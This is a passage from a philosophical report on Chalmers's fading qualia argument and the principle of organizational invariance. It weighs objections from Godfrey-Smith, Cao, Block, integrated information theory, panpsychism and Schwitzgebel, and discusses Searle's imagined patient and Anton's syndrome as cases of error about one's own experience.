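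The half-replaced brain in the fading qualia argument therefore works differently from Dave's. Its behaviour must differ too, at least in timing and in how much an action varies from one occasion to the next. Godfrey-Smith thinks the many internal differences that cause these differences in behaviour could affect experience, though he does not think behaviour itself determines experience. He allows that an artificial system could have experience like ours, but it would need something like living activity, which ordinary computing hardware lacks.

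Cao reaches a similar conclusion from the number of functions each part of a brain has to perform. Anything heavy enough can serve as a doorstop, but few materials can bend, conduct electricity and let oxygen through. Each added function rules out more materials, so a replacement that does everything a neuron does, at the right speed and in the right place, may have to be very much like a neuron. Cao uses colour as an example. The brain's greyish-pink colour does nothing for its functioning, but plausibly no set of green materials could duplicate all its functions. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green isomorph, even though being green has nothing to do with the mind.

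Even a powerful computer inside the chip might be unable to simulate the missing chemistry in the time and space available inside a skull, though such a simulation may be possible in theory. Cao argues that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation.

The chip may not need that much detail, though, because it has to reproduce the neuron's effects, and these can stay the same through many changes in the molecules behind them. Cao cites a version of this point from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, who compares living systems to a tornado that keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. If brains work this way, the patterns that matter may exist at a level above single cells, where other materials could reproduce them. Cao doubts that such patterns exist for a whole mind, but she is agnostic or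 even optimistic about narrow abilities that researchers test under restricted conditions.

Her conclusion is moderate. In 1967 the philosopher Hilary Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different physical systems could have the same psychological properties, and she argues that this is much less likely than it seemed. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg (2018) argues in *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?* that Godfrey-Smith's use of metabolism fails to explain how experience arises from living activity. Even if Rosenberg is right, the objection to the silicon isomorph stands, because it requires only that cells and chips do different things.

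### The cost of a finer grain

If Godfrey-Smith and Cao are right, no silicon isomorph of Dave is possible. Chalmers can reply that their view is compatible with the principle of organizational invariance, because the principle is conditional. Cao agrees that her argument and the principle are compatible.

The reply protects the principle at a price. Which systems count as isomorphs depends on how much of the original has to match, and the list gets shorter as the grain gets finer:

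| What has to match | Possible isomorphs of Dave |
|---|---|
| The pattern of spikes among neurons | Networks of chips, and perhaps a population with radios |
| Diffusing chemicals, glial cells, weak electric fields and structural change as well | Perhaps only systems of living cells, or of parts very much like them |
| Every event, to the last ion and the last fraction of a millisecond | Only near-perfect physical duplicates |

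With the description in the first row, the principle has striking consequences for machines, but an opponent can object that the description omits processes on which experience may depend. With the description in the last row, hardly anyone would object, and even Searle can accept that a physical duplicate of Dave would have Dave's experiences. But the principle is then compatible with the view that biochemistry matters, and it implies nothing about silicon.

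Chalmers tries to fix the grain of description by requiring just enough detail to determine behavioural dispositions. Godfrey-Smith replies that behaviour can also be described at finer or coarser grains. A person may lift an arm a millimetre higher or a millisecond later than last time, and nobody can say how much of this variation a "perfect" duplicate has to reproduce. In his view, two systems can be functionally similar only to some degree.

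Chalmers answered Godfrey-Smith's 2023 talk with a passage from *The Conscious Mind*. Neurons are noisy, so even the original brain's results vary within a certain range. Suppose a neuron takes between 9 and 12 milliseconds to respond to a particular input. A chip that always takes 10 milliseconds responds each time as the neuron might have. Chalmers concludes that a close approximation is as good as the real thing for duplicating our cognitive capacities.

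Godfrey-Smith accepts that, for a single operation, a chip is close enough if its timing falls within the neuron's normal range. But he objects that this range shifts as the neuron changes with use. If an hour of activity moved it to between 7 and 9 milliseconds, a chip that still took 10 would fall outside it, and small discrepancies across billions of chips would accumulate. A better chip would update its own timing, so the objection depends on how closely it could track the neuron's changes over a long period.

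Small discrepancies, such as a delay of one millisecond, would hardly remove Joe's false belief that he sees bright red. To rule out a case like Joe's, Godfrey-Smith needs differences large enough to alter what the half-replaced person believes or how well he thinks. He may be entitled to assume such differences, because he denies that the cognitive features behind Joe's behaviour stay fixed. But if those features changed enough, Joe might remark that the colours were fading, or become too confused to judge. His experience and functioning would then decline together, as they do when someone falls asleep. Nobody knows whether replacement by silicon would have effects of this size.

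In *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel combines this objection with one about introspection. He thinks that a strict functional duplicate of a person in silicon is probably impossible, and that even if it were possible, there would be little reason to trust its introspection. He therefore thinks the replacement argument fails. He and Jeremy Pober still defend a "Copernican" principle that humans are not specially privileged in consciousness among behaviourally sophisticated beings, and he does not conclude that neurons are special. If a thousand species across the universe planned, talked and cooperated in complex ways, it would be a suspicious coincidence if only humans had experiences.

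This argument does not require any alien to be an isomorph of a human, so it avoids the problem of choosing a grain. Its implications for machines designed to resemble people are less clear. In another 2025 post, Schwitzgebel writes that a cleverly engineered nonconscious machine might pass any reasonable test of outward conversation.

### Processes below the level of computation

Block's more recent work poses a different challenge, which remains even if the chips do everything Chalmers requires. In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (published online in 2025 and in print in 2026), Block argues that many theories of consciousness overlook the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?*, he distinguishes computational processes, which fill certain causal roles, from the "subcomputational" processes that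 realize those roles. He thinks there is a serious possibility that the subcomputational processes are necessary for consciousness.

The three-part system from the start of the report illustrates the distinction. C's computational role is to go on if A and B were both on. A magnet that pulls a relay's metal arm can realize this role, and so can Carla with her card. Block anticipates the question of whether the magnet is itself computing something, and replies that if we keep looking at lower levels, we eventually reach processes that are not computations.

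One candidate is the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signals in nervous systems. Godfrey-Smith reports this suggestion from Block but has a doubt about it. A purely chemical brain might be too slow for complex animals, and a purely electrical one might not rewire easily in response to experience, so any advanced nervous system might well end up using both in alternation. That would explain why brains have this feature, but not what it has to do with conscious experience.

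Other writers place more weight on life itself. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The physicist Sean Carroll, introducing an interview with Block on his podcast Mindscape, says that Block is more open-minded about the material than Seth is. In *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice*, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) go further than Seth, taking consciousness to be fundamental and self-maintaining life to be its necessary physical sign. On their view, a machine that perfectly imitated a person would still have no experience.

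A view like Block's has to allow that Joe could exist. Joe's computations are the same as Dave's, and if the missing biology matters, his experience fades while his judgments stay the same. Block therefore has to reject the introspection premise, and he does. Chalmers can ask why the alternation between electricity and chemistry should matter if it makes no difference to anything the brain does. If it does make a difference, a fine enough description of the brain's organization would include it, and the dispute would again be about how fine that description needs to be.

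### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has developed since the early 2000s, gives a reason to deny that function is enough for consciousness. On this theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, and two systems that give the same outputs for the same inputs can differ completely in this respect.

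Moon and Pae (2018), in *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information*, explain how the theory measures this. One starts with a set of parts in a particular state and works out how far that state narrows down what the same parts could have been doing just before and could do next. This is the information the set has about itself. One then finds the way of cutting the connections between the parts that loses the least information. The information lost in this cut exists only in the whole and is called integrated information, written Φ (phi). Finally, one compares the set's Φ with that of larger, smaller and overlapping sets. In the 2014 version of the theory, the set is conscious only if its Φ is higher than theirs.

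The three relays have a Φ of zero. A depends only on the outside input, B depends on A, and C depends on both A and B. C does not affect A or B, so a cut that blocks influence from C to the other two changes nothing. If an engineer ran a wire from C back to A, so that A also depended on C, each relay would affect the others and depend on them, and Φ could then be above zero.

An engineer can often get the same behaviour with or without feedback loops. Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, discusses Jake Hanson and Sara Walker's example of an electronic tollbooth that steps through a cycle of eight states. Its circuit can be built with or without feedback and still give the same outputs for the same inputs. According to integrated information theory, only the version with feedback could have any experience.

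Chalmers can accept that verdict, because the two tollbooth circuits share only the overall sequence of states and are not isomorphs in his sense. The theory conflicts with his principle only if it implies that true isomorphs can differ in consciousness, and whether it does depends on how one builds the silicon brain.

Suppose first that a separate chip replaces each neuron, with the same connections to its neighbours. The feedback between neurons remains as feedback between chips. Since the theory places no restriction on materials, such a brain could be about as conscious as the original. But under the theory, the network of chips would not count as a conscious whole if the circuits inside a single chip had a higher Φ than the network.

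A simulation of the same brain on one conventional computer is a different physical object. In 2015, Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argued that it would experience nothing, even if it simulated every synapse, because each transistor's state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine, so the computer breaks up into many small systems with very low Φ. This reason is less decisive than it sounds, because a neuron also receives direct input from only a tiny part of the brain. With 10,000 connections per cell and 100 billion cells, that is one neuron in ten million. The claim about computers therefore depends on how their connections are arranged.

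Here the theory does conflict with Chalmers's view. He would count the simulation as an isomorph because every simulated neuron depends on the others in the right way, which is also why he counts the clerk's sheet of paper. Tononi and Koch look instead at the transistors, which don't depend on one another in that way.

*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) uses a replacement story against them. Replacing each neuron with its own chip would not serve Shanahan's purpose, because the physical feedback would remain. In his version, tiny robots send each neuron's input signals to an external computer, which calculates the output and sends it back. Whenever the computer takes over a neuron, it also takes over that neuron's connections to others it is already simulating. The physical feedback gradually disappears, and Shanahan infers that the theory implies that experience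 would fade.

Shanahan makes Tononi the patient and keeps the procedure secret from him. The resulting Twin Tononi behaves just as Tononi would have and still defends the theory. Then he sees a scan showing that his neurons are inactive and that a computer produces everything he says. He can doubt the scan, deny that he is conscious or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan expects him to give up the objection, because Tononi and Koch hold that the only thing a person can be absolutely certain of is their own consciousness. The real Tononi would have to say that his twin is wrong and has no experience.

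Shanahan adds that a high Φ plays no part in causing people to say they are conscious. A machine that measured its own Φ could correctly report a low value, but nobody comes to believe they are conscious by measuring anything. The same kinds of causes lead Tononi and his twin to claim certainty, so Shanahan cannot see why the original is more entitled to it than the twin. Tononi could borrow Chalmers's answer that we are directly aware of our experiences. The original would then have something the twin lacks, although both would describe it in the same words. The patient halfway through the procedure is a greater problem for the theory because, like Joe, he is conscious.

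In another variation, Shanahan imagines offering Tononi $10,000 to let someone torture the digital twin. The experimenters would erase all memory of the torture before restoring the biological brain. If the theory is true, nobody suffers. Shanahan suspects that no defender of the theory would accept. He is probably right, but someone 90 percent sure of the theory would still see a 10 percent chance of being tortured. That is reason enough to refuse, so a refusal would show only that the person was not certain.

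Moon and Pae report that Michael Cerullo also objected in 2015 that the theory leads to fading qualia. If a circuit without feedback can do the work of one with feedback, a surgeon could replace the patient's feedback circuits one by one, and Φ would fall while the patient's behaviour stayed the same. Moon and Pae raise a related worry about evolution. If unconscious systems could do everything that conscious ones do, it is a mystery what consciousness is for. They advise the theory's defenders to pay more attention to people's access to their own experience.

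The defenders have kept to their position. Graham Findlay, Tononi, Koch and colleagues argued for it in a 2024 paper, *Dissociating artificial intelligence from artificial consciousness*. They can hold it consistently if they reject the introspection premise, but then nobody could test the theory by what a half-simulated patient says about his experience.

### Panpsychism and the principle

Panpsychism is, roughly, the view that mind exists throughout the universe. It also makes experience depend on something besides organization, yet Chalmers has shown sympathy for both panpsychism and the principle. In *What Panpsychists Should Reject*, Sebastián argues that the two are incompatible. He concentrates on a moderate version. Physics describes what particles do but not their inner nature, and on this version, that nature enables them to produce consciousness when they form a brain.

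One attraction of the view is that it answers the zombie argument. If consciousness depends on the inner nature of matter, someone who imagines a physically identical world without experience may be imagining particles that behave like ours but have a different inner nature. In that case, being able to imagine a zombie world is not evidence that experience is something added to matter.

Sebastián asks what happens when chips replace the neurons of someone who is looking at an apple. If the experience vanishes or changes, the principle is false. If it stays the same, very different arrangements of particles produce the same experience, and he concludes that the inner nature of the particles does not determine what the experience is like. A panpsychist might answer that this inner nature determines only whether there is experience at all. But then one could imagine a world with the same particles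 and different experiences, which would allow a new version of the zombie argument.

His conclusion about inner nature does not quite follow. In a town where every brick is red, a house and a chimney have the same colour despite their different shapes, and that colour still comes from the bricks. Neurons and chips consist of the same kinds of particles, so the particles' inner nature could contribute to how red looks in both cases. In a world with different particles, the same organization might produce another experience. The panpsychist would still have to explain why functional organization is the only aspect of how particles form a brain that makes a difference to experience.

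Sebastián's other argument imagines a world with two kinds of matter that no physical test can tell apart, only one of which can produce experience. Marta lives in this world and has a terrible headache. A surgeon replaces the circuit responsible for the pain with a physical duplicate made of the other kind of matter. The pain stops, but Marta goes on believing that her head hurts. A panpsychist who answers the zombie argument in the way described must either allow that such a world is possible or make the much stronger claim that only one kind of inner nature could support the physical behaviour of matter.

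Our physical evidence would be the same in Marta's world as in a world with only one kind of matter. Sebastián concludes that a panpsychist has no good reason to believe that cases like Joe's do not happen in our world, and so no good reason to believe the principle. He says that calling Marta's case implausible does not help, because people in her world would find it just as implausible and would be wrong.

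This sets a high standard for evidence. Sebastián defends it with the example of a clock that reads ten. Someone meeting a friend can rely on the clock, but someone with a very important appointment may need to rule out that it has stopped. He thinks a debate about panpsychism similarly requires ruling out worlds like Marta's. But one can have good reason to believe something without ruling out every alternative. A world with one kind of matter is simpler than a world with two kinds that behave identically. A panpsychist who considers Marta's world improbable for that reason can still accept the principle, though with less confidence.

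## Searle's patient and Anton's syndrome: being wrong about one's own experience

Joe believes he sees bright red when he sees only faded pink, and he has no way of finding out. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle imagined a patient who loses his experience during the same kind of operation but knows that he is losing it. If such a patient is possible, an isomorph can have beliefs that the original lacks, and the belief premise is false. Some real patients are blind but insist they can see, which raises a problem for the introspection premise instead.

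### The patient who hears his own voice

Searle asks the reader to imagine being a patient whose doctors are implanting silicon in his brain. The patient's experience is shrinking while his outward behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees, he sees nothing and wants to cry out that he is going blind. Instead he hears his own voice, which he no longer controls, say that there is a red object in front of him. As the operation continues, his experience shrinks to nothing, and nobody else can tell.

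As Chalmers reads the story, Searle accepts that the patient's experience could fade but denies that the patient would be mistaken about it. The patient's beliefs are true, but they no longer affect what he says or does. Searle also considers a case in which the silicon slowly paralyses the patient. Chalmers sets this case aside because a paralysed patient has lost his original organization, so the principle of organizational invariance does not apply.

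Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could support the new beliefs, just as nothing in Joe's could support the belief that everything has gone dim. The patient's amazement and his wish to cry out are additional mental states, so something in his brain has to support them. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they do when they support the ordinary belief that he sees something red, and Searle is unlikely to say that the chips support the additional states. The only remaining candidate is some interaction between neurons and silicon, which would have to produce a whole new train of thought without altering a single signal.

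This reply requires that two systems with the same organization cannot differ in what they believe. That doesn't require functionalism about belief, but it is a stronger claim than saying that beliefs depend on the brain. The patient's brain differs physically from his original one, so an opponent could hold that physical facts determine all his beliefs and that silicon changes them. Chalmers answers that the rule connecting brains with beliefs would then be absurdly arbitrary, since a system made of neurons would enjoy the colours while a silicon system with the same organization would despair.

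Searle's view that a mind needs the causal powers of a brain suggests a better option, close to Pylyshyn's story. Replacing neurons would remove beliefs rather than add them, so Chalmers's point about room for new beliefs does not count against this version. The patient would not believe that he was going blind, but he would gradually stop believing that he could see. The belief premise would still be false, and Joe might not be systematically wrong, because many of his apparent beliefs would no longer be beliefs. But Joe would then be conscious and talk sensibly about the game while only partly understanding what he says, which is also hard to accept.

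Chalmers's own view that an experience may be part of a person's belief about it raises a different problem for the belief premise. If so, organization cannot fix the belief unless it also fixes the experience, which is what the argument is supposed to prove. A post on the blog Vacchablogga suggests a weaker premise that avoids this problem, namely that organization fixes a person's judgments about whether their experience has changed. This is enough if one person undergoes the whole series of operations. He starts out experiencing bright red, ends up experiencing faded pink or nothing, and judges throughout that his experience has not changed.

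The weaker premise also helps with a dispute about words. Michael Tye, who defends a version of the fading qualia argument, argues that if the chips took away a patient's feeling of pain, the word "pain" would come to express a new concept, acquired in a way that no other concept is. He concludes that neither the concept nor the feeling changes. Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, replies that a concept of an experience may include a kind of sample of it. Dave's sample of a headache would be a throb, Joe's would be a twinge, and Robot's would be a sample of nothing. The concepts would therefore change along with the experiences, and Block sees no problem with their arising in a way that other concepts do not. On Block's account, what Joe says about his headache might be true in his own terms, but he would be wrong if he said it was as bad as before the operation.

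### Blind people who insist that they see

The surgeon could begin with the cells that process vision. If experience disappears from each region as she replaces it, Joe will at some point be blind but still sincerely describe the players' uniforms. Mogensen points out that people with Anton's syndrome are in a similar position. He thinks Chalmers has to explain why Joe's unnoticed blindness is much harder to accept than a real condition.

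Anton's syndrome is a rare complication of cortical blindness, in which damage to both sides of the brain destroys sight, usually by affecting the visual cortex in the occipital lobes, at the back of the head. The eyes still work, and the pupils may still contract in bright light. *Anton Syndrome Following Recurrent Hemorrhagic Stroke*, a case report, describes the syndrome as a failure to recognize this blindness. Patients deny that they are blind or seem unaware of it, and they may confabulate, which means that they describe things they cannot see, with no intent to deceive. Stroke is a prominent cause.

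*Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman with infarcts (areas of tissue killed by a lack of blood) in both occipital lobes. She walked into objects, denied that she had lost any sight, and invented descriptions of her surroundings.

*Confusion in Acute Occipital Infarcts* describes another woman with infarcts in both occipital lobes. She felt around her table to find things, but when staff asked her, she denied that she could not see and described objects or people around the room. Staff often wrote in her notes that she was hallucinating. She scored 0 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory, attention, language and reasoning, and scored 0 again before she left for a nursing home.

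A third patient, a 57-year-old man, had two episodes of blindness five years apart. According to *Recurrent Bilateral Occipital Infarct with Cortical Blindness and Anton Syndrome*, the first strokes in his occipital lobes left him able to perceive only light, and he did not deny his blindness. His only other neurological deficit at that time was slurred speech. After further strokes in the same lobes, he developed Anton's syndrome.

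Chalmers replies that patients who deny their blindness are not fully rational. Once the mechanisms that form beliefs are damaged, "anything goes", and a patient might as well believe that he is Napoleon. But Joe reasons as well as Dave, and nothing in his conversation suggests a disorder.

The woman who scored 0 fits this reply, though her doctors warn that her blindness and her difficulty in engaging with the test limit what can be concluded from the score. Blindness alone could not explain a zero, because 22 of the 30 points are for tasks that need no sight, such as repeating sentences and giving the date. The 57-year-old man also fits. He already had severe sight loss, but he began to deny his blindness only after further brain damage.

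The additional fault may not be a fault in reasoning. Gabriel Anton suggested that the damaged visual areas are in effect disconnected from the areas for speech, which produce a made-up answer when they receive no input. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* repeats his explanation. If he was right, the error starts with a missing signal, and a patient's reasoning about other things could be sound. But a sound reasoner who kept walking into furniture would start to suspect that something was wrong with her eyes. The patients don't draw this conclusion, which suggests that their reasoning is impaired, at least about their own sight.

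Joe avoids the furniture, catches the ball, reads the scoreboard and passes every eye test, so all the evidence he can gather fits his belief that he sees normally. Chalmers is therefore right that Joe is more rational than patients with Anton's syndrome. The comparison also suggests how a rational being could be so mistaken, because Joe could be wrong without ignoring any evidence.

Another reason not to rely on Anton's syndrome as a counterexample to the introspection premise is that some patients may be having visual experiences. The patient in *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* sometimes became agitated and talked to himself, and his doctors thought he might also have Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people who have lost their sight see things that are not there. If a patient has vivid hallucinations, he is right that he is having visual experiences,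 even though he is wrong about his surroundings. Chalmers says only that people who deny their blindness "likely" have no visual experiences.

Block uses a different condition, anosognosia for hemiplegia, in which people paralysed on one side deny the paralysis. Told by a doctor to raise the paralysed arm, a patient may say that it is moving while it lies in plain view on the bed. Block cites Fotopoulou and colleagues, who argued in 2010 that hallucination probably does not explain these claims. If so, the patient may be experiencing a motionless arm and saying that it moves. Block admits that in the videos he has watched, nobody asks the patients whether they have an experience of moving the arm, so although they are certainly wrong about the arm, their error about experience is an inference. He also grants that they are irrational by Chalmers's standard, since they try to walk on a paralysed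 leg and fall.

### Is Joe's introspection impaired?

Block's main objection does not depend on these patients. Chalmers says that Joe has no "functional pathology", a phrase Block finds ambiguous. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that they are seeing pink, but Joe's does not. He says that he sees bright red and would deny seeing pink. Block asks why an experience that lacks its normal effect on belief should not count as pathological. Joe is normal only in the sense that his parts affect one another as Dave's do. Block sees no reason to prefer that sense unless one already assumes that function determines experience, so he calls the argument question-begging.

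In the numbered version of the argument, the ambiguity affects steps 8 and 9. According to step 8, a conscious, rational being whose thinking is unimpaired is not systematically wrong about its own experience. According to step 9, Joe's thinking is unimpaired. If impairment includes any breakdown between experience and judgment, step 8 holds, but Joe is impaired and step 9 is false. If impairment means only a difference in functional organization, step 9 is true, but step 8 needs support from something other than functionalism.

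Chalmers could try to avoid both problems by listing the conditions that make people unreliable about their experience, such as distraction and self-deception, and noting that Joe has none of them. Block replies that leaving Joe's own condition off the list begs the question again. He thinks we can learn what belongs on the list only by studying empirically how experience produces judgments. He also separates the mechanisms of rationality, which handle reasoning, evaluation and decisions, from those of perception. Joe's mechanisms of rationality could all work perfectly even if his experience had stopped influencing them.

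Block illustrates the point with a theory he does not accept. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose proposed that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny tubes that help a cell keep its shape. Silicon chips have no microtubules, so on this theory experience would fade during the operation although the patient kept talking as before. Hameroff and Penrose could say that in every familiar case microtubule activity underlies people's reports about their experience, which is why those reports are accurate. Joe has lost some of his microtubules, so his errors would not count against the theory. Block thinks a defender of any other biological theory, including his own, can say the same.

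Block compares Joe's situation with Bertrand Russell's old sceptical story, in which the world came into existence a moment ago with all its misleading evidence of a past. A message on Block's phone that reads "Just ran out of milk" would then be false, since there never was any milk. Block says that the lack of a familiar precedent for error on this scale does not make the story impossible. The comparison does not entirely help him, because Chalmers claims only that cases like Joe's are implausible, and almost everyone finds it implausible that the world is a moment old. Block needs a positive reason to take Joe more seriously than Russell's story, and the only one he has is the possibility that experience depends on biology.

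Even so, Block's charge is fair to the step as Chalmers states it. Chalmers infers that Joe's mechanisms are working well from Joe's being an isomorph. Chalmers could instead call Joe unimpaired because Joe draws sensible conclusions, keeps his beliefs consistent and responds to evidence. That description does not assume functionalism. The introspection premise would then be a claim about all conscious beings that reason well in this sense, and we would have to ask what evidence supports it.

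### Errors in healthy people

The ordinary brain may provide counterexamples. When something appears before the eyes, activity spreads from the primary visual cortex to areas that respond to more complex features. Those areas then send signals back, and this exchange is called recurrent processing. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that a visual experience occurs once there is recurrent processing within the visual areas at the back of the brain, even if no other part of the brain responds.

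The main alternative is the global workspace theory, according to which visual activity becomes conscious only when it sets off wider activity through long connections to the frontal cortex. Block's *Theories of Consciousness* explains the difference by distinguishing the perceptual systems that supply representations from the mechanisms that use them to report, reason, decide and remember. In the workspace theory, a representation is conscious only when those mechanisms can use it, while Lamme's theory allows it to be conscious before it reaches them or without ever reaching them.

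A healthy person could therefore have an experience and be unable to report it. In *Consciousness, accessibility, and the mesh between psychology and neuroscience* (2007), Block asks how scientists could detect such an experience, given that they normally rely on reports. The obvious method is to identify the neural basis of experience in clear cases, where people are confident and nobody doubts them, and then look for the same kind of activity where reports are unavailable. Block's puzzle is that the machinery that produces reports is also active in the clear cases, so scientists would already have to know whether it is part of the neural basis of experience.

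An experiment that George Sperling published in 1960 helps explain why people find the theory attractive. He flashed three rows of four letters on a screen for a fraction of a second. People could name only about four of the twelve letters, though they often said they had seen more. But if a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to report, they could name about three of its four letters, whichever row it was. So information about roughly nine letters must have been available when the tone sounded. Block takes this as evidence that people experience more than they can report. Others reply that the information was unconscious until the tone directed attention to it.

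Mogensen concludes that theories like Lamme's strongly suggest that people's experience can differ from what they can introspect, even without any pathology. This weakens the introspection premise but gives no example of anyone like Joe. People in Sperling's experiment have, at most, more experience than they can describe, while Joe describes experience that he does not have. Lamme's theory also does not by itself predict that Joe's experience would fade, because chips that copied the neurons' signals would also copy the feedback between visual areas. Someone who thinks that silicon dims experience needs a further reason.

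In 2010 Schwitzgebel gave an example closer to Joe's case. Some people say their experience is extremely rich at every moment, and that they see detail across the whole visual field while also hearing sounds, smelling smells and feeling their feet in their shoes. Others say they experience only the one or two things they are attending to. Schwitzgebel argues that the two groups disagree about a fact, and that neither their use of words nor real differences between them can explain this. If he is right, at least one group is badly wrong about its own experience. If experience is sparse, many healthy people overestimate theirs, as Joe does.

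He also explains how they could make this mistake. Someone who wonders whether they can feel their feet may produce the feeling by attending to them, just as opening a refrigerator to check the light turns it on, and then suppose that the feeling was there all along. Schwitzgebel concludes that if ordinary people could be this wrong about the richness of their experience, it is not absurd to suppose that Joe could be too.

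But the disagreement mostly concerns experience outside the focus of attention, and people can correct some of their opinions about it by thinking harder or taking part in experiments. Joe is wrong about the red shirt he is staring at, and no experiment he could take part in would correct him. Chalmers can allow many errors about the background of experience and still say that attentive people are usually right about what is in front of them.

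### What an undecided reader should believe

Schwitzgebel raised a different objection in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (October 2024), which leaves aside his doubts about ordinary introspection. He argues that the argument has to convince someone who is undecided and suspects that Robot might only imitate a conscious person, since people who already believe Robot is conscious do not need it. Robot says that it sees bright red, just as Dave does. An undecided person cannot take this as good evidence, because doing so would already settle whether Robot is conscious.

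An undecided reader is supposed to find it incredible that Joe could be wrong when he says the same words as Robot. Schwitzgebel considers two systems that are close together in the series. If Robot has no experience, neither does the system nearer to Robot, though the one nearer to Dave might still have a little. An undecided reader has no reason to trust what the nearly all-silicon system says about its experience, and it would be odd to have complete confidence in what its neighbour says. The reader could extend trust in Dave along the series towards Robot, or extend doubt about Robot towards Dave. Schwitzgebel sees nothing in the story that favours either procedure.

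What these systems do may also not count as introspection. If introspection by definition requires contact with a real experience, then Robot does not introspect and only produces sentences that sound introspective. Someone who believes introspection never fails could accept this, but would then have to ask whether Joe is introspecting when he describes the uniforms.

Schwitzgebel supports his doubts with a deliberately crude model. Suppose that the brain has an introspection module that forms judgments about experience by querying other parts of the brain. To judge whether an experience of red is occurring, it queries the occipital lobe and relies on the reply. If a surgeon replaces the occipital lobe with silicon chips that send the same signals the neurons would have sent, the module gets the same reply as before, whether or not the silicon supports an experience of red. If it doesn't,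 we should expect the module's judgment to be mistaken. Real introspection is surely less tidy, but Schwitzgebel thinks the point applies to any process that depends on signals from the replaced parts.

A car's dashboard might have a light that comes on whenever current flows through the headlamp. A mechanic then replaces the headlamp bulb with a resistor that draws the same current, so the dashboard light still comes on but the road stays dark. Even if the light has been accurate for twenty years, that record is no reason to trust it now, because the current had always produced a beam before the replacement. Chalmers thinks experience is like the current, which the resistor preserves, while his opponents suspect it is like the beam, which is lost.

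Schwitzgebel says that the argument should not move an undecided reader, which seems a little too strong. Someone who had never thought about the intermediate cases might learn from it that doubting Robot's experience means accepting that there could be people who have lost half their experience and can never find out. That is a real drawback, and Schwitzgebel grants that treating every system in the series as conscious and accurate would be more elegant. But the reader he describes already suspects that nature may be inelegant in this respect.

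### When every known case is biological

Chalmers does not say that Joe's existence would be contradictory. In an online discussion that Block cites, the philosopher Adam Pautz notes that the absence of people like Joe must then be a contingent fact about our world. Establishing a contingent fact normally requires evidence, and it would be strange to do it by reflection alone. Chalmers does appeal to evidence when he says that people are generally right about their experience in every familiar case.

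Vacchablogga questions how much evidence there is even for this. The usual way to find out what people are experiencing is to ask them, and their answers cannot be used to check themselves. Other evidence is available but weak. People mostly do not contradict themselves about what they experienced at noon, and those who wince and scream rarely deny being in pain. People who are reliable about history and chemistry may also be reliable about themselves. None of this would reveal an error that affected people's speech, behavior and memory in the same way.

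But suppose healthy people are generally right about their own experience. The introspection premise covers every conscious, rational being whose thinking is unimpaired. A more cautious premise covers only such beings who have always been made of the same material as humans. All known cases fit both premises, and Joe would be a counterexample only to the broader one. Performing the operation would not help decide between them, because an isomorph would report that nothing had changed whichever premise was true.

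Someone might be 60 percent confident that the broader premise is true, and 40 percent confident that accuracy is guaranteed only for beings of living tissue. Suppose this person watches a thousand operations, and after each one the patient says that everything looks the same. That answer was equally probable under both hypotheses, so the person should still be 60 percent confident. The only evidence that might favor one hypothesis is the patient's own experience, but if it faded, the patient could not recognize this or remember it afterwards.

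People often generalize beyond the cases they have examined. Nobody doubts that copper on Mars conducts electricity, although "all copper on Earth conducts" fits the measurements made on Earth equally well. The restriction to Earth is arbitrary because no one has any reason to think location matters. Whether the restriction to living tissue is arbitrary depends on whether one has a reason to think material matters to experience. Someone who takes Block's biological view seriously has such a reason, and also has the signal-based explanation of why introspection would fail in silicon. For someone who finds that view unmotivated, the broader premise is simpler and therefore more probable. But as Vacchablogga points out, that person could argue directly from simplicity to the principle of organizational invariance, without imagining any operations.

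A defender of the premise can ask how those who reject it know that they are not in Joe's position. They cannot appeal to evolution, because an animal that is right about its experience survives no better than an isomorph that is wrong. Vacchablogga suggests that researchers may have to assume the premise, since they cannot build a theory of consciousness if they know nothing about their own. This practical reason does not make the premise more likely to be true. Someone developing a drug might likewise have to assume something about its chemistry to make progress, but that would not make the untested drug safe to take. For the same reason, Vacchablogga advises against relying on the assumption when deciding whether to upload one's mind to a computer.

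Chalmers answers the sceptical worry by saying that each of us is directly aware of our experience. Macpherson (2010), in *A Disjunctive Theory of Introspection*, discusses zombies and Anton's syndrome in connection with a model from the philosophy of perception. Disjunctivists about perception hold that seeing a tree and hallucinating one are substantially different, even if the person cannot tell them apart. If introspection works the same way, Dave is in contact with his bright red experience, while Joe is in a different state that only seems the same to him. Dave's knowledge would then be secure even if Joe existed, which would weaken the argument that Joe must be impossible because otherwise nobody could trust introspection.

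The remaining generalization is well supported for living people who are paying attention. How confidently one can extend it to silicon depends on how likely one already thought it was that biology matters. In the earlier calculation, someone with a 5 percent doubt about each of the five premises had to be at least 75 percent confident of the conclusion. If that person's doubt about the introspection premise rises to 40 percent, the guaranteed minimum falls to 40 percent, and any confidence above that needs other support.

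## Switching between a neural and a silicon circuit

The fading argument cannot rule out inverted qualia, because a series of systems whose experiences range from red to blue need not include anyone who is wrong about his experience. Chalmers therefore adds the dancing qualia argument, in which one person has both experiences in quick succession and so has a change to notice.

### Ten steps from red to blue

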